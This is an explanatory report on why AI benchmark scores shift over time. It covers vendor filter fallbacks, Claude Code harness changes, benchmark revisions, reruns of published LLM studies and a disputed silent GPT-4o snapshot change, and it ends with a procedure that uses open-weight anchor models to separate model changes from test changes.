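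On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because of new US export controls (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It restored access on 1 July under the same model name, but with stricter filters for coding and cybersecurity, which passed risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model's score on the Apex Sway benchmark was about 10 points lower than in June. Scores fell most on tasks that involved monitoring running software and were more stable on integration tasks.

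The filters could explain such a pattern, since they act on the subject of a request, but only if they affected many runs. Even if Opus 4.8's pass rate on these tasks were 30 points lower than Fable 5's, the filters would have had to switch a third of all runs to Opus 4.8 to lower the score by 10 points. So some of the drop may be noise or the result of another change.

### The same model in an updated harness

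In spring 2026, users of Claude Code again complained that Claude had got worse, and this time the cause was the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which affected developers who called the models directly from their own harnesses.

| Change to Claude Code | Models | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March to 7 April |
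| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 26 March to 10 April |
| New instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic made the first and third changes on purpose, to save time and tokens. It had meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. As a result, the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

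These changes would have affected benchmark scores differently. The lower default would have reduced scores only for testers who did not set the effort level explicitly. The deletion bug would not have affected most test runs, since few sit idle for an hour. The word limits applied to every run. Anthropic afterwards ran a broad set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

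Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests was affected. It reports that its own evaluations didn't reproduce the complaints at first, and that weeks of testing had shown no harm from the word limits. So a steady benchmark score is only weak evidence that users are getting the same service as before.

### When the benchmark changes

Testers revise a benchmark when some of its tasks are faulty or when models pass nearly every task, and scores from before and after a revision can't be compared directly. Version 5.0 of the general index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 command-line tasks that each model attempts three times. The company now lists two earlier versions, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard, as legacy tests.

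The benchmark version can affect a score more than the choice of model does. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored about 60 points lower on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's index, so a version change with that effect would lower a model's index score by about 6 points even if the model stayed the same.

Running some models on both versions of a benchmark gives a rough conversion between their scores. It will not be exact, because some models do better on new tasks than others, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on the extended BrowseComp.

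A task can also change while its wording stays the same. Online Mind2Web uses live websites, where a redesigned page or a new login screen can make an old task harder or impossible. Software libraries and outside interfaces can change too. When Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun 18 published studies for *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, six had problems with library versions and one relied on an outside interface that its owner had since withdrawn.

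### Rerunning published results

Angermeir and colleagues started with 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were usable. The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results.

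They couldn't fully reproduce any of the five. Two held up in part and three didn't. These are some of the figures:

| What the study measured | Published | 95% range in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Programs correctly translated from Python | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Programs correctly translated from Go | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% |
| Quality score for summaries of Java code | 17.0 | 19.0–19.6 |
| Precision in finding security flaws | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |
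| Accuracy in finding security flaws | 51.8% | 50.3–53.8% |

The translation results fell by at least 24 points, but this doesn't show that OpenAI changed a model. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a snapshot. They also had to build their own environment for the five programming languages. Either the snapshot or the environment could explain part of the gap.

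Rerunning the code summary study changed a comparison as well as the scores. The study had proposed a way of adding information to prompts. In the reruns, this method still slightly beat the standard prompt for Java but did worse for Python and PHP. The paper hadn't named an exact snapshot either, and the newer version of GPT-3.5 may have needed different prompts.

Missing files and incomplete instructions stopped more reruns than anything OpenAI did. The code for ten of the 18 studies didn't specify the exact model version. Angermeir and colleagues found no sign that results were easier to reproduce when the code did specify it, but five usable studies are far too few to test this. The studies mostly used single prompts rather than agents, which depend on more software and are probably harder to rerun.

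### Models that no one can run again

Retired models affected five of the 18 studies. Most of the code summary study used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that is no longer available, so no one can repeat the experiments that measured the effect of each kind of added information. Another study used text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has also withdrawn.

A retired model's score still shows how the model did on the day it was tested. But if the testers later fix the grader or update the harness, they can't find out how the old model would have done under the new conditions. A leaderboard that mixes retired and current models may therefore compare scores from different tests.

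Vendors decide how long a hosted model stays available. Anthropic sets a separate retirement schedule for each model name, and a model can also become unavailable without notice, as Fable 5 did for 19 days in June. Anyone who has saved a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it.

### One GPT-4o snapshot with opposite results

OpenAI says of its pinned snapshots that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Angermeir and colleagues quote this promise and consider it untested. Liu (2026) infers in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* that OpenAI did change a pinned snapshot.

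Liu used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o as a judge. In each round, the test program randomly picked one of 11 prompting strategies, such as working step by step or reasoning by analogy, and a DeepSeek model used that strategy to answer a task. GPT-4o compared the answer with one from a fixed strategy. The program then became more likely to pick the strategy again if its answer won and less likely if it lost.

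Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task carry over to another. The measure, called coupling, compares the final weights of the strategies after two kinds of training:

coupling = distance between the weights after text tasks then visual tasks, and the weights after visual tasks only / length of the visual-only weights

A coupling of 0 means that the text tasks left no trace. Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

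| Date in 2026 | Service used to reach GPT-4o | Repeats | Average coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | api2d | 8 | 1.18 |
| June | api2d | 8 | 0.00 |
| 27 June | DMXAPI | 5 | 1.25 |

The difference between the May and June results is far too large to be luck, but a significance test can't identify its cause. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but three details suggest another cause.

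The June coupling was exactly zero in all eight repeats. Because the program picks strategies at random, two separate rounds of training should end with slightly different weights even if the judge has no preferences. Exact zeros suggest that the weights never changed, which could happen if GPT-4o's replies were empty or the program couldn't read them. Elsewhere in the study, a GPT-4o run ended with equal weights for every strategy and an accuracy of zero, and Liu excluded it as a fault in the data.

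The effect was also back on 27 June. If OpenAI had updated the snapshot, it would have had to undo the update within weeks or apply it to only some customers.

Finally, the first two batches went through api2d, an intermediary that could have sent the requests to another model in June or altered the replies. Liu argues that the last batch rules out a fault in the intermediary, but it shows only that api2d didn't create the strong effect in May. Api2d could still have caused the zeros. Liu describes the DMXAPI run as a replication on the official API in one place and writes in another that no such replication took place.

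A broken June batch is therefore more likely than a changed snapshot. The judge's raw replies, or a run on OpenAI's own service on the same day, could show which it was. But the study doesn't confirm OpenAI's promise, since a few repeats with one measure could miss a small change.

### A procedure for comparing over time

Testers sometimes have only an old score for a model. In *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation*, Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues (2026) compared recent general models with an older one trained specifically to write programs for quantum computers. They took the older model's score of 46.5% from an earlier paper, used the same version of the benchmark and recorded the versions of the new models. GPT-5.2 scored 61.6% without extra help.

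The earlier paper also reported scores for open-weight models, including 37.6% for StarCoder2-15B. If Novo and colleagues had run that model again, they could have checked whether their set-up gave the same result as the old one. This is the idea behind an anchor, an unchanging model that testers run every time.

A tester who plans to compare scores over time can take four steps:

1. Record the snapshot, provider, harness version, effort setting and date of every run, and save the raw replies.
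2. Keep a set of tasks whose files, software libraries and graders never change, with saved copies of web pages in place of live ones.
3. Run all the models in the same few days, taking turns on each task.
4. Run an open-weight anchor alongside them, from saved weights on the tester's own machine and with the same serving software each time.

Alternating between models protects a comparison from anything that affects every model, such as a harness update halfway through, but not from a fault at one vendor. Spreading each model's repeats over several days helps because such a fault may then show up as one day of low scores. Testers should also check the vendors' incident reports again some weeks later, given how long Anthropic's took to appear in 2025.

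Saved replies can show whether a model has changed, but not through a word-for-word comparison, because even an unchanged model can word its replies differently. At a temperature of 0.7, Nicholson got a new answer on almost every repeat from both models she tested. Gao and colleagues designed a statistical test for comparing providers, which is more suitable because it can also compare a batch of answers from March with a batch from September.

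### Separating the model's change from the test's

Suppose a tester runs the same 100 tasks five times each in March and again in September, but has to change the harness and the judge in between.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 60% | 52% |
| Anchor | 40% | 34% |

The anchor's weights and serving software are the same as before, so its fall must come from the test or from noise. If the test became harder for both models in the same way, their odds of passing should have fallen by the same factor:

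anchor's odds in March = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667

anchor's odds in September = 0.34 / 0.66 = 0.515

factor = 0.515 / 0.667 = 0.773

hosted model's odds in March = 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

expected odds in September = 1.5 × 0.773 = 1.16

expected pass rate = 1.16 / 2.16 = 53.7%

The hosted model scored 52%, 8 points lower than before. Changes in the test caused about 6.3 points of that fall, and changes in the model or its service caused the other 1.7. If the anchor had stayed at 40%, changes in the model or its service would have caused all 8 points.

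Luck in the runs sets a limit on what this can detect. If results vary from run to run as much as GPT-6 Astra's did on ShellBench, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points:

√(0.088 / 500) = 0.013

The margin of error on the hosted model's change is then about 3.7 points. Correcting for the anchor adds two more uncertain scores and raises the margin to about 5.2 points. The remaining 1.7 points could easily be noise, while a fall of 8 points with a steady anchor would be a real change. Because the anchor costs little to run, the tester could run it 20 times per task instead of five, which would lower the margin to about 4 points.

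The calculation fails if the new harness suits one model better than the other, as Claude Code suited Sonnet better than Astra. Using two anchors from different developers gives some protection against this. If their odds change by very different factors, the tester shouldn't apply either factor to the hosted model. Each anchor also has to pass a reasonable share of the tasks, or its score will barely fall when the test gets harder.

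An anchor model can't show whether a newer model was trained on the answers, because the anchor's weights date from before the answers leaked. Only tasks that the tester has kept private can guard against that.

When the anchor's score holds steady and the hosted model's score falls, the tester can run the same snapshot through a second provider to find out whether the service is at fault. This check would have suited Sonnet 4 in August 2025, because the routing error barely affected customers who used the model through Google Cloud.
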